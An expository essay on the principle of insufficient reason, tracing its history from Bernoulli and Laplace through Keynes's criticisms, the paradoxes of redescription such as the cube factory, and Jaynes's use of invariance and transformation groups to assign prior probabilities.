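# The principle of insufficient reason and Jaynes's use of invariance to assign prior probabilities

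## What does the principle of insufficient reason say?

The principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference, is the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when one has no reason to favor any of them over the others. The usual illustration is a die. A spectator waiting for a die to be thrown knows only that it has six faces, one of which will end uppermost. She has no reason to expect any face rather than another, so she gives all six the same probability. The six probabilities must add up to 1, so each is 1/6.

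Mathematicians have reasoned this way since probability theory began in the seventeenth century, and critics have attacked the reasoning since the eighteenth. The rule still matters because much of statistics starts from probabilities assigned before any data are collected. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes tried to rescue the rule by applying indifference to whole problems instead of single outcomes.

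### Degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem

The spectator's 1/6 is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly her information supports expecting a given face, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who had seen the thrower swap in a die with a six on every side would rightly hold a different degree of belief about the same throw. Many statisticians instead use "probability" to mean the proportion of throws that yield the face in a long series. In that sense, the spectator would have to watch a great many throws before she could state a probability.

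The six faces of a die form a partition, which is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The probabilities over a partition sum to 1, so if it has n members and there is no reason to prefer any of them, each gets 1/n. The probability of a combination is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so an even number gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. The same throw has other partitions, such as "six" and "not six", and applying the principle to more than one of them can give contradictory probabilities.

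A prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns before taking certain data into account. The posterior is the set she holds afterwards, and Bayes' theorem leads from the one to the other. Suppose a drawer holds two dice, an ordinary one and one with a six on three of its faces, for which the probability of throwing a six is 1/2. Anna takes a die without looking at it, throws it, and hears that it came up six. If she began with probability 1/2 for each die, she multiplies each prior by the probability of a six with that die:

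ordinary die: 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12
altered die: 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/12

She then divides each product by their total, 4/12, to get 1/4 for the ordinary die and 3/4 for the altered one. Ben hears the same result but starts with 9/10 for the ordinary die, perhaps because he knows that it usually lies at the front of the drawer. His products are 0.15 and 0.05, so he ends with 3/4 for the ordinary die. Anna and Ben apply the same theorem to the same throw, and they favor different dice only because they started with different priors, which Bayes' theorem does not supply.

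### Densities, and what happens when the quantity changes

Lengths, times and masses vary continuously, so it is not useful to give each exact value its own share of the probability. Statisticians instead use a density, a function whose area over an interval is the probability that the quantity lies there. The natural extension of the principle is a flat density, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length.

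When we re-express a quantity, its probability density has to change with it. Suppose someone has a flat density, f(x) = 1, for the side x of a square, which lies between 0 and 1 metre. Squaring x gives her no new information, so every statement about the area, y = x², must have the same probability as the matching statement about the side. The side is below 1/2 metre exactly when the area is below 1/4 square metre, so both have probability 1/2. Half of the probability for the area therefore lies in the lowest quarter of its range, and her density for the area cannot be flat.

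To find it, consider a thin strip of sides from x to x + dx. The matching strip of areas runs from y to y + dy, and the two strips must carry the same probability:

g(y) |dy| = f(x) |dx|, and so g(y) = f(x) |dx/dy|.

Here x = √y, which makes dx/dy = 1/(2√y), and the density for the area is g(y) = 1/(2√y). The area under that curve from 0 to 1/4 is √(1/4) = 1/2, as it should be. The factor |dx/dy| goes by the name of the Jacobian. It corrects for the way squaring stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Sides between 0.10 and 0.11 metres correspond to a strip of areas only 0.0021 wide, while sides between 0.90 and 0.91 correspond to a strip 0.0181 wide. Each strip has probability 0.01, so the density for the area averages about 4.8 in the narrow strip and about 0.55 in the wide one. (The bars, for absolute value, are there for cases such as y = 1/x, in which one quantity falls as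 the other rises.)

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) distinguished a prior's form from its content. The formula must change when the prior is written for a different quantity, but the beliefs it expresses stay the same. The Jacobian rule guarantees this, but it doesn't determine which quantity should have the flat density in the first place.

### Laplace, Keynes and the two names

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its classical form in his *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités* of 1814. To find the probability of an event, one identifies a set of equally possible cases, which Laplace explained as "cases about whose existence we are equally uncertain", and divides the number favourable to the event by the total. For an even number on a die, this gives 3/6. Indifference is part of how Laplace defines "equally possible", and Blaheta points out in *The Principle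 of Indifference*, a short history of the rule, that Laplace never stated it as a separate principle.

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) stated the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* in order to criticise it. In his formulation, if we know of no reason to ascribe one of several alternatives to a subject rather than another, the alternatives have equal probabilities relative to that knowledge. The result therefore depends on what someone knows, and more information may overturn it without showing that it was wrong before. Keynes began his criticism by pointing out that we can infer equal probabilities from the absence of any ground for unequal ones only if any two probabilities are either equal or unequal. He thought that some pairs are neither, because they cannot be compared at all. If so, the spectator's ignorance might leave her with no definite comparison between the four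 and the two.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, states the principle without mentioning probability: if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes, we should give each equal belief. To get a probability of 1/6 for each face of a die, we must also assume that beliefs behave like probabilities and so add up to 1. Hardly anyone objects to this assumption for a die, but Norton thinks it is the real source of the trouble that people blame on the principle.

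The idea is about a century older than Laplace's essay. Keynes credits it to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, and Blaheta quotes the closest passage in Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713. Bernoulli reasoned that when an urn holds known numbers of white and black balls, each ball is equally likely to come out, because there is no reason why one should emerge more readily than another. He was speaking only of the urn, but his nephew Daniel Bernoulli argued more generally in 1738 that if two people face identical risks, and there is no reason to expect that either will see his wishes better fulfilled, the risks must count as equal in value.

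Neither Bernoulli nor Laplace had a name for the rule. According to Blaheta, the German scholar Johannes von Kries first named it in 1886, calling it the *Princip des mangelnden Grundes*, the principle of insufficient (literally, lacking) reason. Von Kries also seems to have given the first general statement of the rule, which is that cases are equally possible when our current knowledge gives us no reason to consider one more probable than another. Keynes found the phrase "non-sufficient reason" clumsy and replaced it with "principle of indifference". He wrote as if mathematicians of Laplace's time had used the older name, but the texts Blaheta collected do not support this.

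### Two grounds for the same 1/6

Suppose a toolmaker has measured the die's edges and checked its balance, and knows that the faces differ only in their markings. Like the spectator, she gives each face a probability of 1/6. Her reason is something she knows about the die, whereas the spectator's reason is the lack of any knowledge that distinguishes the faces. The two reasons are easy to confuse because they lead to the same number.

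Keynes, following an example from the mathematician Emanuel Czuber, says explicitly that a spectator may treat the faces of a die as equally likely as long as she has no reason to suspect any particular irregularity. She does not have to know that the die is regular or that its faces have come up equally often in the past.

How little this requires is clearest in an extreme case. A gambler knows for certain that the die is loaded. One face comes up half the time and each of the others one time in ten, but he has no idea which face is the favoured one. By the principle each face has a probability of 1/6 of being the favourite, and his probability for a six on the next throw is

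1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

The gambler is sure that the die is lopsided and the toolmaker is sure that it is not, but both give each face a probability of 1/6 until they see data. If the first throw is a six, Bayes' theorem raises the gambler's probability that six is the favoured face from 1/6 to 1/2, and his probability for a second six becomes 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.3. The toolmaker's probability for a second six stays at 1/6, provided that she also trusts the throwing.

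Norton makes the same distinction in general terms. He takes the principle of indifference to be purely epistemic, a matter of what somebody knows, and contrasts it with physical symmetry, in which every fact that favours one outcome is matched by a fact that favours each of the others. He considers physical symmetry the more reliable guide for dice and darts. In his course text *HPS 0628 Paradox*, he shows how one gets from physical symmetry to the principle. The mechanics of coin tossing gives us good reason to treat heads and tails alike, and it also leaves us with no reason to favour either. The principle comes from taking the phrase "no reason to favor" and relying on it alone in every case, whether or not any mechanics supports it.

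In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes warned that having no reason to prefer one event to another is not enough to make the events occur equally often. He also held that the strong inclination to assign equal probabilities to the two sides of a coin comes from positive knowledge of its symmetry, and weakens when that knowledge is missing. The gambler, for example, gives a six probability 1/6 while being certain that in the long run sixes will make up either a half or a tenth of the throws. A probability that rests on ignorance alone therefore can't be used to forecast frequencies, though this doesn't count against the principle as a rule about belief.

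Czuber leaned toward keeping only the toolmaker's ground and dropping the spectator's. He preferred what he called a principle of compelling reason, on which a probability has objective meaning only if definite knowledge supports it. But he admitted that we can't do without the principle of insufficient reason altogether. Keynes agreed, because incomplete experience never yields a judgment of equal probability without some further principle or intuition. Even the toolmaker's case seems open to doubt, because her measurements describe the die but not how it will be thrown.

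### Why statisticians want a rule for priors

The obvious alternative is to reject probabilities that come from ignorance. The first such protest that Keynes knew of came from the English mathematician Leslie Ellis in 1842. In a separate paper, on the method of least squares, Ellis wrote that "mere ignorance is no ground for any inference whatever". The logician John Venn shared that view and built on it a theory in which probabilities are proportions in actual series of events.

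By the 1960s most statisticians held this view. Jaynes called them the orthodox school and described their policy as refusing to use prior probabilities unless the prior information consists of frequencies. He objected that people often know relevant things that are not frequencies. Suppose we know in advance that some quantity cannot exceed 6. A conventional analysis that leaves this out may give a best estimate of 8, with an interval from 7 to 9. A Bayesian cannot make this mistake, because her prior is zero above 6 and so her posterior is zero there too. Jaynes thought that ignoring weaker prior information was more dangerous in practice, because the resulting errors are harder to notice.

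The statistician Abraham Wald wanted to find a foundation for statistics that would avoid the supposed mistakes of Bayes and Laplace. According to Jaynes, Wald's work in decision theory ended up showing that once the data, the probabilities of data under each hypothesis and the loss from each kind of error are fixed, only the prior is left as a basis for choosing among the remaining decisions.

Leonard J. Savage and the personalistic school accepted priors and let each person use their own. Two people with the same evidence may then start from different probabilities without either being unreasonable. Jaynes rejected this approach in science. He argued that an engineer's opinion about a machine's reliability deserves weight because it rests on calculations of stress and rates of wear, and that the analysis should use those facts instead of the opinion. A personalist could reply that the facts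 seldom determine a single prior, and Jaynes conceded at the time that there was no general method for deriving one from them.

Jaynes took a position between the two schools, wanting each state of knowledge to determine exactly one prior. Such a prior is subjective in that it describes what a person knows, and objective in that anyone with the same information would assign the same one. He suspected that priors seem more personal than the probabilities in a textbook coin-tossing problem mainly because everyone accepts a theory for calculating the coin-tossing probabilities, while no one had yet produced one for priors. The principle of insufficient reason is the oldest attempt at a theory for assigning priors.

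## When does treating possibilities equally lead to contradiction?

The spectator who gave each face of the die a probability of 1/6 could have listed the possibilities differently, as "six" and "not six". If she again sees no reason to favor either, she must assign a probability of 1/2 to rolling a six, which contradicts her earlier value of 1/6. She can't settle on 1/2 either, because the same reasoning gives 1/2 to every other face, and the six probabilities would add up to 3.

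Hardly anyone finds this case difficult, because "not six" covers five faces, and that seems an excellent reason to expect it. But the principle as stated includes no rule for treating the number of cases as a reason, and in other examples the number is much less persuasive.

Keynes described a man who lives in France, Ireland or Great Britain. We know nothing about the size or population of these countries, so France gets a probability of 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, the man lives either there or in France, and France gets 1/2. Keynes found it implausible that the British Isles should get a larger share because they contain two countries, since the number of names we know for the parts of a region is no evidence of how many people live in it.

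Kass and Wasserman's 1996 review, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeats an example from Glenn Shafer about whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are life and no life, treating them equally gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, life has a probability of 1/3. It is hard to say which list is the natural one.

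### The cube factory

The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because they can be described in endlessly many ways. In *Indifference*, a chapter published in 1989, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes iron cubes. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 1 unit long. How probable is it that the side is at most 1/2? The face area and the volume also lie between 0 and 1, and we seem to have no more reason to favor particular values of the side than of the area or the volume.

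| Quantity with a uniform density | What "side at most 1/2" amounts to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| side | side at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| face area | area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| volume | volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that we could go beyond volume and restate the question in terms of the fourth power of the side, the fifth, and so on. If the k-th power of the side has a uniform density, the probability is (1/2)^k. Since k can be any positive real number, we can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing k.

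This follows from the Jacobian rule, g(y) = f(x) |dx/dy|. If f and g are both flat, |dx/dy| must be constant, so y = a + bx for constants a and b. A uniform density therefore stays uniform under a change of unit or a shift of the zero point, such as the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not under any other smooth change of variable. Squares, cubes, reciprocals and logarithms all turn equal intervals into unequal ones.

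Keynes took from von Kries an example in which applying the principle to both a quantity and its reciprocal leads to a contradiction. Suppose we know only that one gram of a substance takes up between 1 and 3 cubic centimetres. By the principle, the volume has probability 1/2 of lying between 1 and 2. But we could equally well apply the principle to the number of grams in a cubic centimetre, which lies between 1/3 and 1. That number has probability 1/2 of lying between 2/3 and 1, which corresponds to a volume between 1 and 1.5. If the volume has probability 1/2 of lying between 1 and 1.5, and also probability 1/2 of lying between 1 and 2, then it has probability 0 of lying between 1.5 and 2, although we have no reason to rule out that range.

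Keynes thought that the two numbers were different conventions for measuring one physical quality. Substances can be ranked by this quality, but equal differences between the numbers need not correspond to equal differences in the quality. Similar trouble arises in geometry, most famously in Joseph Bertrand's problem about a chord drawn at random in a circle.

### What the paradoxes have in common

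Norton finds the same steps in all of these puzzles. We assign equal probabilities to some outcomes, redescribe the outcomes, usually by merging or splitting them, and apply the principle again. The new probabilities contradict the old ones. Someone who applies the principle once and keeps to that description avoids the contradiction, but the principle gives her no reason to keep to it.

Kass and Wasserman show that the finite and continuous puzzles are mathematically the same, using a function g that translates one description into another. For Sirius, g takes each item on the longer list to the item on the shorter list that contains it. "Life" goes to "life", while "planets without life" and "no planets" both go to "no life". If the three items on the longer list have equal probabilities, the shorter list gets 1/3 for life and 2/3 for no life. For the cubes, g takes each side to the corresponding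 volume. No two sides go to the same volume, but g squeezes the lower half of the sides into the lowest eighth of the volumes, so equal probabilities again become unequal, as they do when g sends two items to one.

Redescribing the possibilities causes a contradiction only when the new description splits some possibilities into more parts than others or, for a continuous quantity, stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Suppose that the die always comes to rest squared up with the edge of the table, so that each face can be uppermost in four orientations. The spectator can now list 24 possibilities and give each a probability of 1/24. A six still gets 4/24, or 1/6, because the longer list splits every face into four, so there is no contradiction.

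The principle is least dependable for people who know the least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terrence Fine's 1973 remark that anyone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. Someone who knows less has reason to reject fewer descriptions of the alternatives, so the principle gives her more conflicting probabilities.

### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

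Keynes wanted to restrict the principle rather than abandon it. He held that it does not apply to two alternatives if we know that either of them splits into two possible, mutually exclusive alternatives of the same form as the original pair. By "form" he meant roughly a sentence with a blank in it, such as "the man lives in country ___".

For the die, the sentence is "face ___ is uppermost". "Face 6 is uppermost" does not split into two sentences of this form. It does split into four orientations of the die, but describing them takes a different form of sentence. To put "six" and "not six" into a common form, we need something like "the uppermost face belongs to the group ___". "Not six" then splits into the group of one and two and the group of three, four and five, so the condition rules out the value 1/2 but allows 1/6. Keynes gave the reason that occurs to most people, which is that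 knowing two alternatives consist of different numbers of similar parts is relevant evidence that bears differently on each.

The condition also removes the contradiction in the British Isles example, provided that we define "country" so that no country contains another. But France's probability still depends on which such definition we use. If Great Britain is one country, France gets 1/3. If England, Scotland and Wales are countries instead, there are five possibilities and France gets 1/5. Both lists meet the condition, so it prevents contradictions within a vocabulary but doesn't determine which vocabulary to use.

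Keynes's condition also seems to make it impossible to learn from experience in cases where we plainly should. *On the Principle of Indifference (2012)*, an unpublished defence of the principle, sets out this objection, which comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn that contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. We might treat zero, one and two black balls as equally probable, but Keynes's condition forbids this, because "one black" can come about in two ways. Keynes would instead give 1/4 to each of the four sequences: black-black, black-white, white-black and white-white. If the first ball is black, only black-black and black-white remain, with equal probability, so the second ball is black with probability 1/2, as it was before the first draw. In a longer series, the probability of another black ball would still be 1/2 after 99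 black balls in a row.

If we give 1/3 to each number of black balls, and then split the 1/3 for one black ball equally between its two possible orders, a black first ball raises the probability of a black second ball to 2/3. That looks more sensible, but it requires the kind of equal treatment that Keynes's condition was meant to exclude. Henry Kyburg made this objection to Keynes, arguing that the two uses of the principle are perfectly analogous.

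Keynes's condition allows the principle of insufficient reason only when the alternatives can't be split into further alternatives of the same form. Any interval of a continuous quantity can be split into two shorter intervals, which can be split again. The condition therefore rules out the principle for every continuous quantity, at least when we state the alternatives as intervals of any length we like.

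Keynes proposed a way around this for a point on a line. We divide the line into m intervals of equal length and use the sentence "the point lies in interval number ___". None of these alternatives splits into others of the same form, so each interval gets probability 1/m, and we can make the intervals as short as we please. But the method applies equally well to a cube's side and to its volume. If we cut the range of sides into eight equal intervals, four of them lie below 1/2, so a side below 1/2 has probability 1/2. Doing the same with volumes gives a probability of 1/8, because only one of the eight intervals corresponds to sides below 1/2. Using shorter intervals doesn't bring the two answers closer together. The method therefore avoids the paradox only when we already know which scale to divide equally. Keynes admitted that it fails for the volume of a gram of substance, because we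 have no definite units for judging which ranges are equal.

Keynes also considered A. Nitsche's suggestion to count the smallest intervals that we can physically distinguish. He allowed that this might give the right answer in some cases. But it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how many such intervals there are, and Keynes doubted that counting them would be more than another convention of measurement.

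### Choosing a level of detail

A simpler proposal is to split the possibilities as finely as we can and apply the principle only there. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, tests this with two coins on display. If we list no heads, one head and two heads, each gets 1/3. Splitting "one head" into its two cases gives four cases with 1/4 each, as in textbook coin tossing. But the textbook answer relies on knowing that someone tossed two fair coins independently, and we don't know how these coins came to be on display. They may belong to a collector who wants to show both sides of a rare coin, in which case one head and one tail is almost certain.

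Often there is no finest list of possibilities. In Keynes's example about the color of an unseen book, the principle gives 1/2 to red, 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. Dividing the colors of the spectrum as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem, because there is always a finer division. Giving equal probabilities to equal ranges of wavelength doesn't solve it either, because we can also describe light by its frequency. The ranges from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but they are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide in frequency, so a uniform density over frequency makes the first range more than twice as probable as the second.

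Kass and Wasserman think that splitting is not such a serious problem in practice. They advise using scientific judgment to choose a level of detail that is meaningful for the problem. They cite the historian Stephen Stigler, who says Laplace assumed that someone had already specified the problem so that its outcomes were equally likely. They add that the structure of a decision may determine which distinctions matter. For example, a doctor choosing between two treatments can ignore differences between diseases that call for the same treatment.

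This is sensible advice for a working statistician, but it does not justify the principle as a rule for deriving probabilities from ignorance. A distinction can be irrelevant to a decision without the remaining possibilities being equally probable. For example, the doctor's two treatments may suit very different numbers of diseases. If the scientist's judgment supplies the missing information, the probabilities come from that judgment, and two scientists may judge differently. For continuous quantities, Kass and Wasserman themselves say that avoiding the paradox requires a way to find a privileged parameterization, meaning a quantity whose density should be uniform.

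### Is one description privileged?

Perhaps each case has such a privileged description, and the mistake is to apply the principle to the others. The philosopher Donald Gillies has suggested something like this, and the mathematician Émile Borel held that choosing a point at random on a sphere must mean giving equal probabilities to equal areas of its surface. For the cubes, if we learned that a dial controls how much molten iron the factory pours into each mould, and that someone sets the dial without looking, we would have a reason to spread the probability evenly over volume.

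Being told which quantity is uniform would give us information about the factory. Van Fraassen agrees that more information could help, but he points out that the principle was meant for cases where we lack information. If we need to be told which quantity is uniform, we no longer need the principle.

Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of one description would make it the only one to which indifference should apply. Even if such a property existed, he adds, we might not know enough to tell which description had it, and the paradox would return. Dividing belief equally among the candidate descriptions doesn't solve this, because it applies the principle to a list of descriptions, and the list can change. If side, area and volume each have a probability of 1/3 of being the privileged quantity, the probability that the side is at most 1/2 is the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which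 is 7/24, or about 0.29. Adding the fourth power of the side to the list lowers the average to 15/64, or about 0.23.

A defender can still say that someone too ignorant to pick out the right partition should not assign a probability at all, and keep the principle for people who know enough to do so. Norton accepts that equal probabilities can be proper for such people. This leaves the principle with some uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a prize is behind one of three doors and you choose one, it is implausible to worry that some other description would change your 1/3 chance of being right.

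Knowing more about the descriptions does not help, however, when they are exact counterparts of each other. Norton gives the example of a diamond-shaped board with 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Someone has chosen one square, and we don't know how. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom each have probability 1/5. Both lie in the middle column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But if the five columns are equally probable, the middle column has a probability of only 1/5. A quarter turn of the board swaps the rows and the columns, so we can have no reason to treat the rows, rather than the columns, as equally probable.

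On the board, we can give up both and assign 1/13 to each square. We can't do this with a continuous quantity, which has no equivalent of the squares. Norton regards a symmetrical puzzle of this kind, about a mixture of wine and water, as the strongest form of the paradox.

Van Fraassen argues that the underlying mistake is a failure to respect symmetry between problems. The questions about the side, area and volume of a cube differ only in their wording, and essentially similar problems must have the same solution. The principle of insufficient reason applies to the possibilities within one description of a problem, so it can't guarantee that different descriptions give the same answer.

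## How did Jaynes turn indifference into a requirement of invariance?

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes started from a consistency requirement that whenever we have the same prior information in two problems, we assign the same prior probabilities in both. This is much like van Fraassen's demand that essentially similar problems have the same solution. Jaynes thought that nobody could quarrel with the requirement, though he admitted that it might look too trivial to be useful. It is useful because two problems can look different even when we have the same information about both. If we can turn one problem into another about which we know exactly as much, the same prior has to work for both, which rules out most priors.

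Van Fraassen gives a puzzle, devised by Marcus Moore, that this kind of reasoning solves without a calculation. Two islands lie one behind the other in the middle of a river. Each has a bridge to either bank, and a fifth bridge joins the islands. A storm washed away each bridge with probability 1/2, independently of the others. What is the probability that a traveller can still cross the river on foot?

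Imagine that a boatman is also coming downstream and can pass only where a bridge has gone. The traveller has two bridges on which to start, two on which to finish, and one that connects the two routes. The boatman likewise has two ways in, two ways out and one connection between them. Since each bridge is as likely to be missing as standing, the two men face the same problem and have the same probability of success. But the boat can get through exactly when the traveller can't cross. The two probabilities are therefore equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/2. (Going through all 32 combinations of standing and missing bridges confirms this, since the traveller can cross in 16 of them.)

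The argument uses the fact that the boat gets through only if the traveller is stuck, and the fact that the two men have equal chances. If each bridge had a 90% chance of surviving, the first fact would still be true, but the men's chances would no longer be equal, because the traveller needs standing bridges and the boatman needs missing ones.

### The two-step method

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes described a method with the same two parts. We imagine two observers who describe the same situation differently. A transformation equation relates their probabilities, whether or not the problem has any symmetry. A symmetry equation then states that the observers must use the same function for their probabilities, because they have the same information and the consistency requirement applies. Combining the equations usually gives a condition that only some priors meet.

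Jaynes took this way of reasoning from physics, where Hermann Weyl and Eugene Wigner had used it with great success. He admitted that it is cumbersome when the answer is obvious. Its advantage is that the same steps work when intuition gives no answer or a wrong one.

Others had also used invariance in probability theory before Jaynes. In the 1930s, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior for positive quantities that keeps its form when we replace the quantity by one of its powers. In the 1960s, John Hartigan and Mervyn Stone wrote about related uses of transformations in statistics. Much earlier, the mathematician Henri Poincaré had looked for a distribution of random lines in a plane that stays the same when we shift or turn the plane. According to Jaynes, later authors ignored Poincaré's argument because they saw no reason why real lines, such as straws thrown on a circle, should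 follow that distribution. Jaynes instead looked for the distribution that describes our knowledge of the problem, and he derived its invariance from the details we are not given.

### Swapping two labels

The simplest case is a list of outcomes that, as far as we know, differ only in their labels. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, gave the proof for an imaginary robot that reasons about two versions of a problem, but it also works with two people and a die.

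Clara and David watch the same throw and have the same information. Clara calls the faces by their usual numbers. David calls the face with one pip "face 2" and the face with two pips "face 1", and otherwise uses Clara's names. Let p(k) be the probability that Clara gives to the face she calls k, and q(k) the probability that David gives to the face he calls k. Renaming a face doesn't change how probable it is, so

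q(2) = p(1), q(1) = p(2), and q(k) = p(k) for the other four faces.

These are the transformation equations. They would hold even if Clara and David knew the die was loaded. If both gave the face with one pip a probability of 0.3, Clara would write p(1) = 0.3 and David would write q(2) = 0.3.

Now suppose that whatever they know about either of the two renamed faces, they also know about the other. Clara's information about the faces she calls 1 to 6 is then exactly the same as David's information about the faces he calls 1 to 6. By the consistency requirement,

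q(k) = p(k) for every k.

Setting k = 2 in this symmetry equation and combining the result with the first transformation equation gives p(1) = q(2) = p(2), so the two faces have the same probability. If Clara knows no more about any one face than about the others, the argument works for every pair. All six probabilities are then equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/6. For n outcomes, each has probability 1/n.

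Suppose Clara assigns 1/2 to face 1 and 1/10 to each of the others. David has the same information about the faces under his names, so he should also assign 1/2 to the one he calls face 1. But Clara calls that face 2 and assigns it only 1/10. Any other unequal assignment leads to the same kind of contradiction for some pair of faces.

Jaynes expected readers to be either greatly impressed or greatly disappointed by this proof, and joked that it had taken him two chapters to get back to where Laplace started. Disappointed readers have a point, because the proof still assumes that we know nothing about one face that we don't also know about the other, much as the old principle did. But we now have to produce a transformation and check that it leaves everything we know unchanged.

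This check applies to the labels too. If race organisers number the runners by last year's finishing order, swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes what we know about "runner 1", so the proof doesn't apply. Norton doubts that the two observers have the same information in some of Jaynes's continuous problems, but he accepts the argument for labels that carry no information.

### Groups, orbits and transitivity

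A symmetry of a problem is a reversible transformation of the possibilities that leaves everything known about them unchanged. If swapping faces 1 and 2 is a symmetry, so is swapping them back. If swapping faces 2 and 3 is also a symmetry, so is doing one swap after the other. Doing nothing is a symmetry as well.

The symmetries of a problem form a group, which is a set of transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), the inverse of each member, and the result of performing any two in turn. A prior is invariant if every transformation in the group leaves it unchanged.

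The orbit of a possibility is the set of all possibilities that the group's transformations can carry it to. A group is transitive if it has only one orbit, so that its transformations can carry any possibility to any other. The following table shows four groups that act on the faces of a die.

| Group | Number of transformations | Orbits | Invariant priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity only | 1 | each face by itself | any prior |
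| identity, and swapping 1 and 2 | 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6} | any prior with p(1) = p(2) |
| moving every face to the next number, and 6 to 1, any number of times | 6 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 1/6 for each face |
| all rearrangements | 720 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 1/6 for each face |

An invariant prior gives equal probabilities to all the possibilities in an orbit, because some transformation carries any one of them to any other. So if a transitive group acts on n possibilities, each has probability 1/n. The third group in the table is enough for this, and Jaynes pointed out that a single cyclic rearrangement of all the outcomes makes their probabilities equal. When there are several orbits, the group doesn't determine how to divide the probability among them.

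Jaynes also used groups to define ignorance. He argued in 1968 that "complete ignorance" is too vague to yield a definite prior. We make it precise by listing the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one. If someone learns something that distinguishes face 3 of a die from the others, moving that face no longer gives her an equivalent problem. Her group of transformations is then smaller, and more priors are invariant under it.

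### Why "six" and "not six" cannot change places

The old principle seemed to allow a probability of 1/2 for a six, because "six" and "not six" are two possibilities. Suppose David tries to justify this by swapping the two names, so that he says "six" when Clara says "not six". The transformation equation holds, since his probability for what he calls "six" is her probability for "not six". But the symmetry equation doesn't hold, because Clara's "six" covers one face and David's covers five. Both of them know this, so they don't have the same information about the events they call "six".

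A symmetry of the die permutes its six faces. It carries face 6 to a single face, so it cannot carry "six" to "not six", which comprises the other five faces. It can carry face 6 to face 4, which turns "six" and "not six" into "four" and "not four". A six is therefore as probable as a four, which agrees with the answer of 1/6.

Keynes ruled out 1/2 by the form of the sentences that describe the alternatives, but here the spectator's knowledge of the die rules it out. If she had been told only that exactly one of two statements, A and B, was true, and nothing about what they meant, swapping them would leave her knowledge unchanged, so each would get 1/2. This doesn't contradict the result for the die, because she would be in a different state of knowledge.

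Norton defends a more radical exchange, in which every statement swaps places with its negation. He imagines two code books that assign numbers to messages about "land" and "sea". The number that means "sea" in one book means "not sea" in the other. He argues that if we are ignorant enough, learning that the sender used the other book shouldn't change how strongly we believe the message with that number. He accepts that this exchange can turn a single outcome into a combination of several, but he still counts it as a symmetry because doing it twice restores the original statements.

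Norton's exchange, applied to a die, would give "six" the same degree of belief as "not six", and likewise for every other face. No probability distribution can do this, and Norton concludes that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. The spectator, however, knows that only one face can end uppermost, so "five" and "six" can't both be true, although "not five" and "not six" can. Norton's exchange therefore changes something she knows, and she has no reason to treat it as a symmetry of her problem.

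### The deck of cards and what a problem leaves out

At the end of his 1968 paper, Jaynes distinguished indifference between problems from indifference between events, and he made this distinction central in 1973. He suggested that the principle of insufficient reason had succeeded in exactly those cases where we can restate the argument in terms of equivalent problems.

Jaynes used the example of poker, where the usual question about the probability of a hand doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle. There are 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, and rearranging the cards gives a problem about which we know just as much. If the question has a definite answer, that answer must be the same after every rearrangement. For any two five-card hands, some rearrangement turns one into the other, which means the group of rearrangements is transitive on the hands. All 2,598,960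 possible hands must therefore have the same probability, 1/2,598,960.

Of these hands, 5,148 contain cards of only one suit, so the probability of such a hand is about 0.002. We can't assign probability 1/2 to each of "one suit" and "more than one suit", because no rearrangement of the deck maps the 5,148 hands onto the other 2,593,812.

Jaynes noted that a player who simply judges all hands equally likely does the same calculation. But he considered intuition an unreliable guide to which events are equally likely. He argued that whether two problems are equivalent depends on how they are stated, not on intuition. In his view, every circumstance that the statement leaves unspecified defines an invariance that the solution must have, if a definite solution exists. He proposed to presume that one exists until someone proves otherwise, since people don't seriously pose a problem unless they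 think it has an answer.

Jaynes conceded that many of these invariances are useless. Problems about throwing straws don't usually specify the time of day, the brightness of the star Betelgeuse or the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, so the solution must not depend on any of them. Knowing this doesn't help unless we had thought that they might matter.

In the two-step method, imagining a different time of day doesn't exchange any of the possibilities, so the transformation equation is q(k) = p(k). The symmetry equation is the same, and together they don't rule out any prior. Rearranging the deck does exchange possibilities, so the two equations differ and together restrict the prior.

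It is less clear that the statement of a problem is enough to determine the probabilities without help from intuition. Suppose someone tells us only that a tossed coin will land on heads, on tails or on its edge. Nothing in that statement distinguishes the three outcomes, so if we relied on it alone, we would give each a probability of 1/3. But anyone who has handled coins knows that they rarely come to rest on their edge. That person may accept swapping heads and tails as a symmetry, but not swapping heads and the edge.

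Jaynes answered that a proper statement of the problem must include every circumstance that, by common sense, may influence the result. This rules out the 1/3, but we need common sense to decide when a statement is complete before we can read the invariances from it without relying on intuition.

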